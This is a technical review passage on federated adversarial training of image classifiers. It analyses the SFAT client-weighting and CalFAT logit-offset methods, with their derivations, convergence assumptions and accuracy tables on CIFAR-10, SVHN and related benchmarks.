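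The constants $L$ and $L_z$ limit how fast the loss changes with the parameters and how fast its gradient changes with the input. $D_i$ is the largest of three total variation distances: between the client's altered and unaltered data, between its unaltered data and everyone's, and between everyone's altered and unaltered data. The bound grows with $\rho$, but this doesn't show that the quantity it bounds also grows. Total variation reaches its maximum of 1 when two distributions don't overlap. If altered images are nearly always distinguishable from unaltered ones, $D_i$ is close to 1 however the labels are distributed, so we can learn little about skew from the bound.

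In experiments on SVHN with 40 clients, Ding and colleagues found that the gap between training and test accuracy widened as the attack grew stronger. In separate runs, the gap widened with label skew and narrowed as the number of clients rose. They attribute the effect of stronger attacks to greater differences between clients, though overfitting to those attacks would produce the same pattern. A more direct test would have all clients attack one shared model and then check whether client drift fell.

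### Unequal treatment of classes

Adversarial training also widens the gaps between classes without federation. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) compares error rates by class on CIFAR-10 and finds that adversarial training favours easily predicted classes and sacrifices difficult ones more than ordinary training does. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) finds gaps between classes across data sets, architectures, optimizers and learning schedules, which adversarial training seems to make worse. It attributes the gaps partly to classes that have similar features and so are easily confused.

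When data is pooled, all clients share a single model that classifies some classes poorly. Under label skew, each client's model also has trouble with the classes that are rare in that client's data. If adversarial training sacrifices performance on the classes a model classifies poorly, it will harm different classes on different clients. This extrapolates from centralized results, but similarity between classes makes the damage worse in both centralized and federated training.

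The obvious fix is to give the worst classes more weight in the loss, but this lowered overall accuracy or robustness in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. Fair Robust Learning, the method proposed in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, also reweights classes, and it lowers performance on the better classes, according to *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*.

### The amount of local training

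Shah and colleagues attribute the drift between clients to the number of local epochs of adversarial training each client runs between rounds, which they say also affects how many rounds the global model needs to converge. They worked with a fixed communication budget, so clients could not train less and report more often. Their algorithm, FedDynAT, varies the amount of local training on a schedule, and they report less drift, faster convergence and higher natural and robust accuracy.

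Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they cut local training on CIFAR-10 from ten epochs to one. Robust accuracy against PGD-20 rose from 32.58% to 33.18%, and natural accuracy rose from 57.45% to 57.61%. With one epoch, robust accuracy still fell late in training, though less. If both runs lasted the usual 100 rounds, the one-epoch clients also did only a tenth of the total training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter local training. The problem may have persisted because clients generate new attacks at every step, against a model that local training has already begun to change.

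### SFAT step by step

SFAT leaves the attacks and the clients' training unchanged. Only the averaging differs.

1. The server sends out the global parameters, and each client does its usual adversarial training.
2. Client $i$ returns its parameters $\theta_i$ along with $L_i$, its average loss on its adversarial examples.
3. The server multiplies each loss by the client's share of the data, $n_i/n$, and sorts the results from smallest to largest.
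4. It multiplies the usual FedAvg weights of the first $\hat m$ clients on the list, those with the smallest results, by $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and averages the parameters.

The multiplier is 1.2 with $\alpha=1/11$ and 1.4 with $\alpha=1/6$. If five clients have equal amounts of data and one of them is favoured, a multiplier of 1.4 raises that client's share of the average from 20% to 26% and lowers each other client's share to 18.5%.

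Zhu and colleagues derive this rule by relaxing the training objective. Write $a_i=(n_i/n)L_i$ for client $i$'s contribution to the overall adversarial loss, and number the $m$ clients so that $a_1\le a_2\le\dots\le a_m$. Ordinary federated adversarial training minimizes the sum of the $a_i$. SFAT replaces it with

$$\mathcal{L}^{\alpha}=(1+\alpha)\sum_{i\le\hat m}a_i+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i>\hat m}a_i,\qquad 0\le\alpha<1,\quad \hat m\le m/2 .$$

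Subtracting this from the original sum gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i-\mathcal{L}^{\alpha}=\alpha\Big(\sum_{i>\hat m}a_i-\sum_{i\le\hat m}a_i\Big)\ge 0 .$$

The difference can't be negative because the second group has at least as many clients as the first, and each of its clients contributes at least as much loss. $\mathcal{L}^\alpha$ is therefore a lower bound on the original objective and equals it when $\alpha=0$.

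Suppose five clients contribute 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, for a total of 1.50. With one favoured client and $\alpha=1/6$, $\mathcal{L}^\alpha$ is 1.32, mostly because the coefficients average 0.9 instead of 1. The server rescales the weights, which raises the value to 1.46.

Zhu and colleagues also state that $\mathcal{L}^\alpha$ falls as $\hat m$ rises. As written, it rises, because favouring another client raises that client's coefficient from $1-\alpha$ to $1+\alpha$. In the example, favouring a second client raises $\mathcal{L}^\alpha$ from 1.32 to 1.40, although after rescaling it does fall, from 1.46 to 1.45. The mistake doesn't affect the lower bound. A more basic limitation is that the original objective can stay high while the lower bound is minimized, so the case for SFAT has to rest on its convergence and test results.

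### What the convergence theorems assume

One theorem concerns the relaxed objective when training is not federated. Zhu and colleagues assume that the loss changes smoothly with both the parameters and the image, that the gradient noise is limited, and that the loss is strongly concave in the image. The last condition means that the loss has a single peak as the image varies, which makes the worst attack easy to find. Neural networks do not generally satisfy it. The theorem bounds the average squared gradient by the bound for ordinary adversarial training times

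$$1+\alpha\,\frac{\bar\xi}{n},$$

where $\bar\xi$ is the number of examples at the favoured clients minus the number at the others, averaged over training. With five equal clients, one favoured client and $\alpha=1/6$, the factor is 0.9. They interpret a factor below 1 as faster convergence. But 0.9 is also the average coefficient in the example above. Multiplying any objective by 0.9 makes its gradient smaller without changing where the minimum is, and the server's rescaling undoes that multiplication.

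The proof of the federated theorem follows an existing one for FedAvg. It assumes the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the parameters, so that it has a single minimum, as in regularized logistic regression. If the gradients are bounded and the learning rate falls suitably, SFAT converges to the minimum of its own relaxed objective at a rate of roughly one over the number of rounds. Whether it converges faster than ordinary federated adversarial training depends on the clients' gradient noise and their individual minimum losses, and Zhu and colleagues call the comparison indefinite. They describe one case where SFAT would be faster, which is near the optimum when the noise is small.

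The bound also contains a term proportional to $(E-1)^2$, where $E$ is the number of local training steps. Going from one local epoch to ten makes that term about 100 times as large, but it changed robust accuracy by less than a point in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Ding and colleagues question the smoothness assumption, because the adversarial loss is generally not smooth even when the ordinary loss is. They use smooth approximations of the adversarial loss to bound the gap between training and test loss. For SFAT, they divide the terms for differences between clients by $1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2\hat m}{m}$, which is only 1.08 when a fifth of the clients are favoured and $\alpha=1/6$.

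### Test results

Zhu and colleagues tested SFAT with FedAvg and with FedProx and Scaffold, two algorithms designed for clients whose data differ. FedProx adds a term to each client's loss that penalizes its model for moving away from the global model. Scaffold corrects each client's gradients with an estimate of how they differ from the average. The table shows accuracy with skewed labels, first without SFAT and then with it.

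| Data and algorithm | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 58.13 → 63.36% | 32.56 → 37.14% | 29.17 → 31.66% |
| CIFAR-10, FedProx | 59.95 → 62.04% | 33.83 → 36.64% | 30.11 → 31.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Scaffold | 61.44 → 63.16% | 34.08 → 37.33% | 31.03 → 33.32% |
| CIFAR-100, FedAvg | 34.63 → 35.65% | 15.40 → 16.24% | 12.23 → 12.45% |
| CIFAR-100, Scaffold | 39.98 → 44.13% | 19.34 → 20.22% | 15.29 → 15.80% |
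| SVHN, FedAvg | 91.52 → 91.26% | 68.98 → 72.04% | 66.59 → 68.89% |

With FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and a multiplier of 1.4, SFAT gains 4.6 points against PGD-20 but only 2.5 against AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, its gain against AutoAttack is 0.2 points with FedAvg and 0.5 with Scaffold.

SFAT also helped in larger systems. With 50 clients on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy against PGD-20 from 32.91% to 34.35%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs divided among 455 clients, it raised robust accuracy from 22.20% to 24.14%. The local training method can matter as much as the weighting. With five clients on CIFAR-10 and no SFAT, MART, which puts more emphasis on misclassified examples, reached 36.27% robust accuracy and 56.29% natural accuracy. Adding SFAT raised these to 38.90% and 58.41%.

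When Zhu and colleagues reversed the rule, multiplying the lowest-loss client's weight by 0.8 instead of raising it, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.45% to 50.45% and robust accuracy against PGD-20 fell from 32.58% to 27.86%. A multiplier of 0.6 reduced them to 40.47% and 24.36%, although it lowers the client's share of the average only from 20% to 13%. These drops show that the averaged model is very sensitive to the weights when clients hold different classes.

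The same weighting lowered natural accuracy in ordinary federated training, with both FedAvg and FedProx. This suggests that SFAT corrects a problem specific to adversarial training, though the problem may not depend on label skew. On CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed labels, SFAT with FedAvg raised robust accuracy against PGD-20 from 37.43% to 42.78%, a larger gain than with skewed labels. Natural accuracy fell by about 2 points, whereas it rose by about 6 with skewed labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes the clients' networks overfit in different directions even when their data are alike. This explanation fits the gains in robust accuracy better than the original conjecture, whose effect they expected to be largest on skewed data.

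Client drift may be a symptom of the problem, but reducing it is not enough to restore robustness. In the skewed CIFAR-10 runs, average drift under FedAvg rose from 11.56 at round 10 to 23.49 at round 100 without SFAT, and from 12.21 to 21.86 with it. SFAT reduced final drift by only 7% but raised robust accuracy from 32.58% to 37.17%. FedProx without SFAT nearly halved final drift, to 12.61, but its robust accuracy was only 33.84%. Zhu and colleagues argue that the growth of drift during training matters more than its size, but drift also grew less under FedProx than under FedAvg with SFAT. On SVHN, making the FedProx penalty ten times as strong lowered robust accuracy from 68.44% to 67.15%.

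### Whether a low loss identifies the right clients

A client can have a low adversarial loss because its task is easy. Telling ships from deer is easier than telling ten classes apart, and a client with a single class can reach almost zero loss by always predicting it. Its model would be the most skewed, and SFAT would give it extra weight. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a low loss need not mean a low bias. They point out that the reversed rule failed, and they recorded which client had the lowest loss in each round of one CIFAR-10 experiment. All five clients received the extra weight about equally often. The gap in training accuracy between the best and worst clients also hardly changed, at 32.40 points without SFAT and 32.23 with it.

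This rules out one client dominating that run, but it can't resolve the objection. In the run's $s\%$ split, the clients differ in which classes they mostly have but are equally skewed, so there was no client with heavier skew for the rule to favour. A Dirichlet split, where one client might have two classes and another six, would be a better test.

Multiplying the loss by the client's share of the data also biases the ranking toward small clients. In the Dirichlet split that Chen and colleagues use by default, client 1 has 4,418 images and client 2 has 14,309, so client 1 would rank ahead unless its average loss were more than 3.2 times client 2's. Zhu and colleagues tested unequal amounts of data, including ten SVHN clients with between 50 and 16,700 images each. With FedAvg, SFAT raised robust accuracy in that test from 72.09% to 73.85%. The size of that gain is puzzling, because under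 the stated rule the client with 50 images should nearly always be among those favoured, and raising its weight barely changes the average.

Losses are even harder to compare if some clients skip adversarial training, perhaps because their devices are too slow. These clients' losses on unaltered images would usually be lower, so a single ranking would favour the clients that contribute least to robustness. *Slack Federated Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work, extends the method to such mixed groups. It keeps the original diagnosis and the weighting by client, and adds a variant, SFAT*, that combines the two kinds of client hierarchically instead of in a single step.

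## Correcting the logits for each client's class frequencies

SFAT changes how much each client counts in the average but not how clients train. *CalFAT*, the method behind the corrected loss in the one-epoch test, keeps the averaging weights and changes local training. It adds the logarithm of each client's own class frequencies to the logits during training, so that clients with different class mixes can all fit their data with the same network. This raises natural accuracy by ten points or more in most tests, but accuracy against AutoAttack usually improves by less than one point.

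### A loss built on what the clients share

Under label skew the clients share $p(x\mid y)$ but not their priors, and an ordinary classifier has to learn the two together. But a client can find its priors by counting its labels, so Chen and colleagues have the network learn only the shared part. They let the exponential of a logit stand for $p(x\mid y)$ and put it into Bayes' rule:

$$p_i(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_\theta^y(x)}\,\pi_i^y}{\sum_{c}e^{f_\theta^c(x)}\,\pi_i^c}=\sigma^y\big(f_\theta(x)+\log\pi_i\big).$$

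Here $f_\theta^y(x)$ is the logit of class $y$, $\pi_i^y$ is the client's estimate of the class's prior, and $\sigma^y$ is the softmax probability of class $y$. Unlike a true probability distribution, the exponentials do not sum to one over all images, but this does not affect the result because any factor that all classes share at a given image cancels in the fraction.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the correct class, measured on the altered image $\tilde x$:

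$$\ell_{cce}=-\log\sigma^{y}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x)+\log\pi_i\big).$$

Chen and colleagues call this loss the calibrated cross-entropy. At deployment, the offset $\log\pi_i$ is dropped and the model predicts from $f_\theta(x)$ alone, which amounts to treating all classes as equally common. That is true of the CIFAR-10 test set, but a client with its own class mix might do better with its offset added back.

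In the earlier example, an input is twice as likely under class A as under class B, and the two clients hold A and B in ratios of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. The table splits the correct log-odds of A into the part the offset supplies and the part the network has to learn.

| | Client with 90% A | Client with 10% A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct log-odds of A | log 18 = 2.890 | log(2/9) = −1.504 |
| Supplied by the offset | log 9 = 2.197 | log(1/9) = −2.197 |
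| Left for the network | log 2 = 0.693 | log 2 = 0.693 |

Ordinary cross-entropy would train the two networks toward logit differences of 2.890 and −1.504. Adding the offset trains both toward 0.693, which gives A a probability of 0.667 once the offset is removed.

### The direction of the correction

Chen and colleagues describe their method as giving higher scores to the rare classes by adding $\log\pi_i$ to the logits. The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so the offset lowers a rare class's score, but only in the training loss. To keep the loss small, the network must raise its own logit for that class, and this higher logit remains at deployment, when the offset is no longer added.

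The gradient has the same form as before, with corrected probabilities in place of the plain ones:

$$\frac{\partial\ell_{cce}}{\partial z_c}=\tilde q_c-\mathbf{1}[c=y],\qquad \tilde q_c=\frac{\pi_i^c\,e^{z_c}}{\sum_k \pi_i^k\,e^{z_k}} .$$

Suppose the client with 90% A has a network that gives both classes the same logit. Under ordinary cross-entropy, each image pulls its own class's logit up with a gradient of 0.5, so ten typical images, nine of A and one of B, pull A up by 4.5 and B by 0.5. With the offset, each image of A pulls with a gradient of only 0.1 and each image of B with 0.9, so the same ten images pull both logits up by 0.9. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) likewise observes that in centralized training, when two images have equal logits for their own classes, the one from the rarer class has the larger gradient.

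### Missing classes and the constant δ

If a client has no images of a class, the logarithm of its share is minus infinity. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues estimate the prior as

$$\pi_i^y=\frac{n_i^y}{n_i}+\delta ,$$

where $n_i^y$ is the number of images of class $y$ at the client and $\delta$ is a small positive constant. For a missing class, $\pi_i^y$ is just $\delta$, and the force that pushes its logit down is roughly proportional to $\delta$.

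Suppose a client has three equally common classes and lacks the other seven, and all ten logits start out equal. Under ordinary cross-entropy, each image produces a gradient of 0.1 on each missing class's logit, which pushes that logit down. With $\delta=0.001$, the gradient is 0.001/1.01, about a hundred times smaller. This nearly removes the push that wiped out missing classes in local training, though the remaining gradient still only lowers their logits.

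If a client has cats but no deer, the corrected loss barely penalizes a network for scoring a cat higher as a deer than as a cat. With a prior of one third for cats and $\delta=0.001$, the loss treats the two classes as equally likely when the deer logit is 5.8 higher than the cat logit. At deployment, without the offset, the model would classify a cat with that logit gap as a deer with high confidence. The model must therefore learn the difference from clients that have both classes. In the default CIFAR-10 split, only client 5 has both, with all 5,000 deer but only 173 cats, while client 2 has 4,793 cats and no deer.

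The value of $\delta$ matters, but neither the paper nor the default command in Chen and colleagues' published code specifies it. In the example above, $\delta=0.1$ would only halve the push on a missing class. A large $\delta$ also makes the estimated priors too even. With $\delta=0.01$, the two clients in the A and B example would have target logit differences of 0.777 and 0.609 instead of a common 0.693.

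### The attack loss and the algorithm

CalFAT also puts the offset into the loss that the training attack maximizes. It adapts an idea from TRADES, a centralized method that penalizes a model when its predictions on the altered and unaltered versions of an image differ. The attack searches for the permitted image $x'$ that maximizes

$$\ell_{ckl}=-\sum_{y}\sigma^y\big(f_\theta(x)+\log\pi_i\big)\,\log\sigma^y\big(f_\theta(x')+\log\pi_i\big).$$

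Chen and colleagues call this a calibrated Kullback–Leibler divergence, after a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula as written is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, which differs from the divergence by an amount that does not depend on $x'$, so the same image maximizes both. This loss is another reason to keep $\delta$ above zero, because a missing class with probability exactly zero would contribute zero times minus infinity.

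The whole procedure adds little to federated PGD training:

1. The server sends out the global parameters, and client $i$ computes $\pi_i$ from its label counts.
2. For each training image, the client runs ten steps of PGD on $\ell_{ckl}$ against its current local model.
3. It updates the local model to lower $\ell_{cce}$ on the altered images. Unlike MixFAT, it trains on no unaltered ones.
4. After the agreed number of epochs it returns its parameters, and the server averages them as in FedAvg.

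The client keeps its label counts to itself, and the messages are no longer than before.

The correct label does not appear in $\ell_{ckl}$, so the attack moves the model's prediction away from its current value. If the model already misclassifies an image, the attack can move the prediction toward the correct label. The gradient of $\ell_{ckl}$ is zero at $x'=x$, because the two predictions agree there. PGD therefore has to start from a slightly perturbed image, although the paper's general PGD formula starts from the unaltered one.

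The offset does not remove the local bias of the attacks either. Adding $\log\pi_i$ to a prior-free logit gives back the client's own probabilities, so the training attack still pushes images toward classes that are common at that client and almost never toward missing ones. A test attack uses the logits without the offset and can push toward any class. This mismatch may be one reason the correction helps much less on attacked images than on unaltered ones, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

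### What the second proposition guarantees

With ordinary cross-entropy, the variance $s^2$ of the clients' parameters converges to a nonzero constant. For CalFAT, Chen and colleagues assume that a single parameter vector $\theta^*$, put into the corrected formula, produces the right $p_i(y\mid x)$ at every client. If each client's $\theta_i$ is the maximum likelihood estimate of $\theta^*$, then $s^2$ converges to zero with probability one as the clients' data sets grow. The proof again applies Wald's theorem to each client separately to show that every $\theta_i$ approaches $\theta^*$, so the distances between them shrink to zero.

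The proposition has the same weaknesses as the first one, such as the assumption that the best parameters are unique. Missing classes are a more serious problem here. A client with no deer in its data has no information about what deer look like. If its prior for deer is zero, every deer logit fits its data equally well, and the likelihood has no unique maximum. If the prior is $\delta$, the likelihood keeps rising as the deer logit falls, so it has no finite maximum. In the default split, four of the five clients have no deer, so those four could not recover $\theta^*$ however much data they collected.

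Rare classes are difficult for a different reason, which is that a client may have too few examples to learn from. Client 1 has a single photograph of a dog. The offset gives that photograph a strong gradient, but the network cannot learn from one image what dogs in general look like. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) raises a related objection to the same type of loss in centralized training. The loss assumes that $p(x\mid y)$ is the same in the training and test data, and a model trained on only a few examples of a rare class generalizes poorly to the variety in the test set. The clients' attacks make the assumption doubtful for common classes too.

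### Logit adjustment in centralized training

The training loss comes from work on long-tailed data, where a few classes are common and many are rare. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, train with

$$-\log\sigma^y\big(f_\theta(x)+\tau\log\pi\big),$$

where $\pi$ holds the class frequencies of the whole training set and $\tau$ is a positive number. Setting $\tau=1$ and replacing $\pi$ with each client's own $\pi_i$ gives CalFAT's loss. The offset itself is older, and Menon and colleagues mention its earlier use in correcting for stratified samples.

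Menon and colleagues aim to minimize the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of the individual classes. The best possible classifier for this chooses the class with the largest $p(x\mid y)$, the likelihood of the image given the class, so changing the priors does not change its answers. They prove that their loss with $\tau=1$ is consistent, meaning that minimizing it also minimizes the balanced error, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Weighting each example's loss by the inverse of its class's frequency is consistent too, but it has little effect on a network that can fit all its training data, because a loss of zero stays zero whatever its weight.

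On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, the loss reduced the balanced error from 27.16% to 22.33%. Subtracting $\log\pi$ from the logits after ordinary training did about as well, at 22.60%. Menon and colleagues warn against doing both, because that would apply the correction twice.

Correcting the logits after training is harder in federated learning, because the clients train under different class priors and the averaged model has no single prior to subtract. All classes are equally common in the pooled CIFAR-10 data, so subtracting the logarithm of the pooled frequencies from the global model's logits would not change its predicted probabilities. Each client's offset therefore has to be applied before the models are averaged.

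Menon and colleagues also found that the best $\tau$ for the subtraction is often not 1. Tuning $\tau$ lowered the balanced error further, to 19.08%. They explain that the subtraction assumes correct probabilities, whereas a neural network's predicted probabilities are often wrong. The right size for the logit correction therefore depends on how overconfident the model is, but CalFAT fixes $\tau$ at 1.

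### FedLC and other ways to use class counts

The method in *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration*, FedLC, appeared in the same year as CalFAT and works on unaltered images. Its derivation starts from the same logarithm of the prior but ends with a different offset. It subtracts $\tau\,n_y^{-1/4}$ from the logit of a class with $n_y$ images at the client. The exponent comes from minimizing a bound on the test error,

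$$\frac{1}{d_y\sqrt{n_y}}+\frac{1}{d_c\sqrt{n_c}},$$

where $d_y$ is the margin of class $y$, the smallest amount by which the correct logit exceeds the others. A rarer class should have a larger margin, in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$.

The two offsets order the classes in the same way but differ greatly in size. If each client in the A and B example has 1,000 images, the logarithmic offset between 900 and 100 images is 2.197, while FedLC's is $0.134\,\tau$ and would need a $\tau$ of about 16 to match. With $\tau=1$, the two clients would still be trained toward different logit differences, 2.76 and −1.37. A larger $\tau$ could fix this pair of counts but would be wrong for others, because multiplying every count by ten leaves the logarithmic offset unchanged and shrinks FedLC's by almost half. Menon and colleagues show that a margin based on the fourth root of the class frequency alone is not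 consistent for the balanced error, even with two classes. FedLC's offset therefore brings the clients' targets closer together but does not make them equal. For a missing class, $n_y^{-1/4}$ is infinite, which is why the class drops out of the loss.

The printed formula for FedLC's loss also omits the correct class from the sum in the softmax's denominator. A network could then lower the loss without limit by making all its logits more extreme, so this is probably a mistake in the formula and not how the code works.

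FedLC nevertheless improves accuracy substantially. With 20 clients and 400 rounds on CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of FedAvg from 48.07% to 65.91% at β = 0.1 and from 60.18% to 72.99% at β = 0.5. The gain shrinks sharply when clients train for longer in each round. In another test at β = 0.5, FedLC scored 70.41% and FedAvg 54.25% with one local epoch per round. With 20 local epochs, the scores were 81.99% and 80.61%. Much of the 16-point advantage at one epoch therefore seems to come from faster progress. Chen and colleagues used one local epoch throughout, so their gains may also shrink with more local training.

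*Towards Robust Federated Learning via Logits Calibration on Non-IID Data* (2024) describes a later variant for federated adversarial training that counts classes in each mini-batch instead of in the client's whole data set. It weights each logit by one over the square root of its class's frequency in the batch. These counts are noisy, since a class that makes up 1% of a client's data will be absent from about 28% of random batches of 128 images. Weighting logits also differs from adding an offset. Menon and colleagues, discussing weights applied after training, point out that an offset can lift a class with a negative score above one with a positive score, but a positive weight cannot.

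### Centralized adversarial training with rare classes

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested sixteen set-ups for adversarial training on a long-tailed CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, before any of the federated versions appeared. Most of the set-ups were methods for handling rare classes. With an ordinary linear classifier, natural accuracy was 62.33% and accuracy against AutoAttack was 28.15%. Adding $\tau\log n_y$ to the logits during training raised natural accuracy to 74.46%, but AutoAttack accuracy only to 30.55%. Subtracting the offset after ordinary adversarial training gave almost the same results, 74.25% and 30.45%.

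Robust accuracy is natural accuracy minus the boundary error, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but misclassifies once they are attacked. Correcting for class frequencies increases natural accuracy, but most of the newly correct images lie so close to the boundary between classes that an attack can push them across it. The boundary error rose from 34% to 44%.

Wu and colleagues also found false gains under PGD. Rescaling the classifier's weights by class size after training raised PGD-20 accuracy from 29.30% to 39.05% but left AutoAttack accuracy at 28.23%. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, which depends on the size of the logits. When all logits are very large, the softmax gives the chosen class a probability near 1 and the gradient vanishes. When they are very small, all classes get similar probabilities, and the attack pushes in nearly the same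 direction at every step, regardless of the image.

Their method, RoBal, normalizes features and weights so that logits depend only on the angle between them. It adds class-dependent margins during training and adjusts for class frequency at deployment. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) tested its components and found that the balanced softmax loss (equivalent to logit adjustment with $\tau=1$) performs about as well alone as the complete method.

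Chen and colleagues compared their loss with logit adjustment and RoBal in four federated methods: FedPGD, MixFAT, and federated versions of TRADES and MART. Each cell shows natural accuracy, then accuracy against PGD-20, on CIFAR-10 at β = 0.1.

| Method | No correction | Logit adjustment | RoBal | CalFAT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 46.96 / 26.74% | 59.79 / 28.84% | 61.48 / 29.51% | 63.91 / 30.72% |
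| MixFAT | 53.35 / 26.27% | 57.53 / 27.65% | 58.25 / 27.86% | 60.23 / 28.67% |
| FedTRADES | 46.06 / 26.31% | 58.26 / 27.92% | 59.25 / 28.63% | 63.12 / 30.27% |
| FedMART | 25.67 / 18.10% | 42.01 / 24.92% | 44.26 / 25.57% | 48.85 / 27.19% |

Using any correction at all affects natural accuracy more than the choice of correction does. For accuracy against PGD-20, the use and the choice matter about equally, except in FedMART, where even the weakest correction adds 6.8 points. The differences between the columns are puzzling, because logit adjustment with $\tau=1$ and local priors has the same formula as CalFAT's loss except for $\delta$. Logit adjustment with pooled priors would do nothing on CIFAR-10, so the runs in the second column must have used local frequencies in some form. A different $\tau$, treatment of missing classes or attack loss could explain the remaining 3 to 7 points of natural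 accuracy, but the paper does not specify any of these for the runs.

### How much accuracy CalFAT gains

The main experiments use five clients, β = 0.1 and 150 rounds of one local epoch each, and every client takes part in every round. Chen and colleagues chose few clients because they had in mind hospitals and banks, which can handle adversarial training better than phones can. The experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN use the small convolutional network of McMahan and colleagues. Those on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, use AlexNet, an older and larger network.

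For each measure, the table gives the best score among six other methods, followed by CalFAT's score. The best of the six methods varies from cell to cell.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 53.35 → 64.69% | 34.92 → 44.57% | 58.41 → 84.15% | 34.25 → 49.89% |
| FGSM | 29.30 → 35.03% | 16.18 → 17.63% | 38.30 → 48.38% | 19.62 → 22.31% |
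| PGD-20 | 27.20 → 31.12% | 14.90 → 15.21% | 36.69 → 41.68% | 19.18 → 19.97% |
| CW | 24.38 → 24.69% | 11.80 → 12.01% | 31.24 → 31.66% | 16.78 → 17.42% |
| AutoAttack | 22.47 → 22.91% | 10.87 → 11.49% | 31.63 → 32.57% | 11.98 → 12.30% |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gain falls from 11.3 percentage points on unaltered images to 3.9 against PGD-20, 0.3 against CW and 0.4 against AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, FedPGD still correctly classifies 48% of the test images it gets right without an attack, compared with 35% for CalFAT. The correction lets the global model classify many more unaltered images correctly, but an attacker can change its prediction on nearly all of the additional ones.

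CalFAT gains 4.4 points over FedPGD against PGD-20 but only 0.4 against AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues saw a smaller gap in centralized training, where their offset gained 3.2 points against PGD-20 and 2.4 against AutoAttack. Weak gradients of the kind they describe could have inflated CalFAT's PGD-20 gain, but an additive offset does not rescale the logits, and nobody has shown that they did.

On SVHN, three of the other methods had natural accuracies between 19.5% and 19.9%, and their PGD-20 accuracies were almost the same. About a fifth of the SVHN test images show the digit 1, and the three models had apparently collapsed into predicting 1 for nearly every image, which no attack can easily change. FedGAIRAT did not collapse, but its natural accuracy was 26 points below CalFAT's.

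All methods get worse with more clients, but the advantage in natural accuracy still holds against the best other method for each number of clients.

| Clients | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.39 → 60.26% | 18.47 → 24.32% | 14.66 → 15.41% |
| 50 | 27.73 → 49.86% | 16.98 → 18.79% | 12.13 → 13.22% |
| 100 | 23.86 → 40.69% | 15.37 → 16.19% | 12.05 → 12.51% |

Larger networks improve the PGD-20 results. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CalFAT reached 76.73% natural accuracy and 47.85% accuracy against PGD-20, while the best scores from other methods were 67.54% and 38.25%. Chen and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for these networks, so it is unclear how much of the 9.6-point gain would hold under a stronger attack. Replacing FedAvg with Scaffold raised CalFAT's natural accuracy from 64.69% to 67.16% but lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 22.91% to 21.94%.

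### What the offset accounts for

When labels are evenly distributed, all the priors are equal, so the offset is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. If the offset causes the gain in natural accuracy, the gain should vanish in this case, and it does. CalFAT scored 74.23% on unaltered images, FedTRADES 74.29% and FedPGD 75.89%. Against PGD-20, CalFAT scored 44.68%, slightly above FedTRADES at 44.35% and 2.5 points above FedPGD. Since the offset has no effect here, the lead over FedPGD must come from the attack loss.

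In the same runs, when the labels go from even to β = 0.1, FedPGD loses 28.9 points of natural accuracy and CalFAT loses 9.5. Against PGD-20, FedPGD loses 15.4 points and CalFAT loses 13.6. The correction thus prevents about two thirds of the loss in natural accuracy but only about an eighth of the loss in robust accuracy. This suggests that differences in the clients' class priors are not the only reason skewed labels reduce robustness.

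Chen and colleagues removed the offset from one loss at a time to separate the effects of the two. Each table cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack.

| Skew | Without the corrected training loss | Without the corrected attack loss | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 52.59 / 20.55 / 16.37% | 60.05 / 27.59 / 19.79% | 61.03 / 29.49 / 20.35% |
| β = 0.2 | 63.49 / 20.37 / 17.83% | 70.60 / 27.18 / 21.94% | 71.54 / 29.36 / 22.96% |
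| β = 0.3 | 61.61 / 22.42 / 18.24% | 68.27 / 28.56 / 22.68% | 69.98 / 30.98 / 23.21% |

Changing the loss that updates the network affects the results more than changing the loss that generates the attacks. Wu and colleagues had already found the same in centralized training. Here, changing the attack loss adds 1 to 2 points of natural accuracy, about 2 points against PGD-20, and 0.5 to 1 point against AutoAttack.

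At β = 0.2, using the corrected attack without the corrected training loss raises the score on unaltered images by 11 points over plain FedPGD but lowers the score against PGD-20 by 8 points, as one would expect from training on weaker attacks. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy already has the client's priors in its logits, so adding $\log\pi_i$ counts them twice. That probably makes the attack concentrate even more on the client's common classes.

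Training still requires adversarial examples. When Chen and colleagues trained CalFAT only on unaltered SVHN images, its accuracy against PGD-20 was 1.25%. Accuracy rose to 32.35% when 30% of the training examples were adversarial and to 41.64% when all of them were.

### Figures that do not agree

The ablation and a separate set of results on label skew both include the complete method on CIFAR-10 at the same three values of β. The natural accuracies agree to within 0.03 points and the PGD-20 accuracies to within 0.02, so the two tables seem to describe the same or very similar models, but the AutoAttack figures differ widely.

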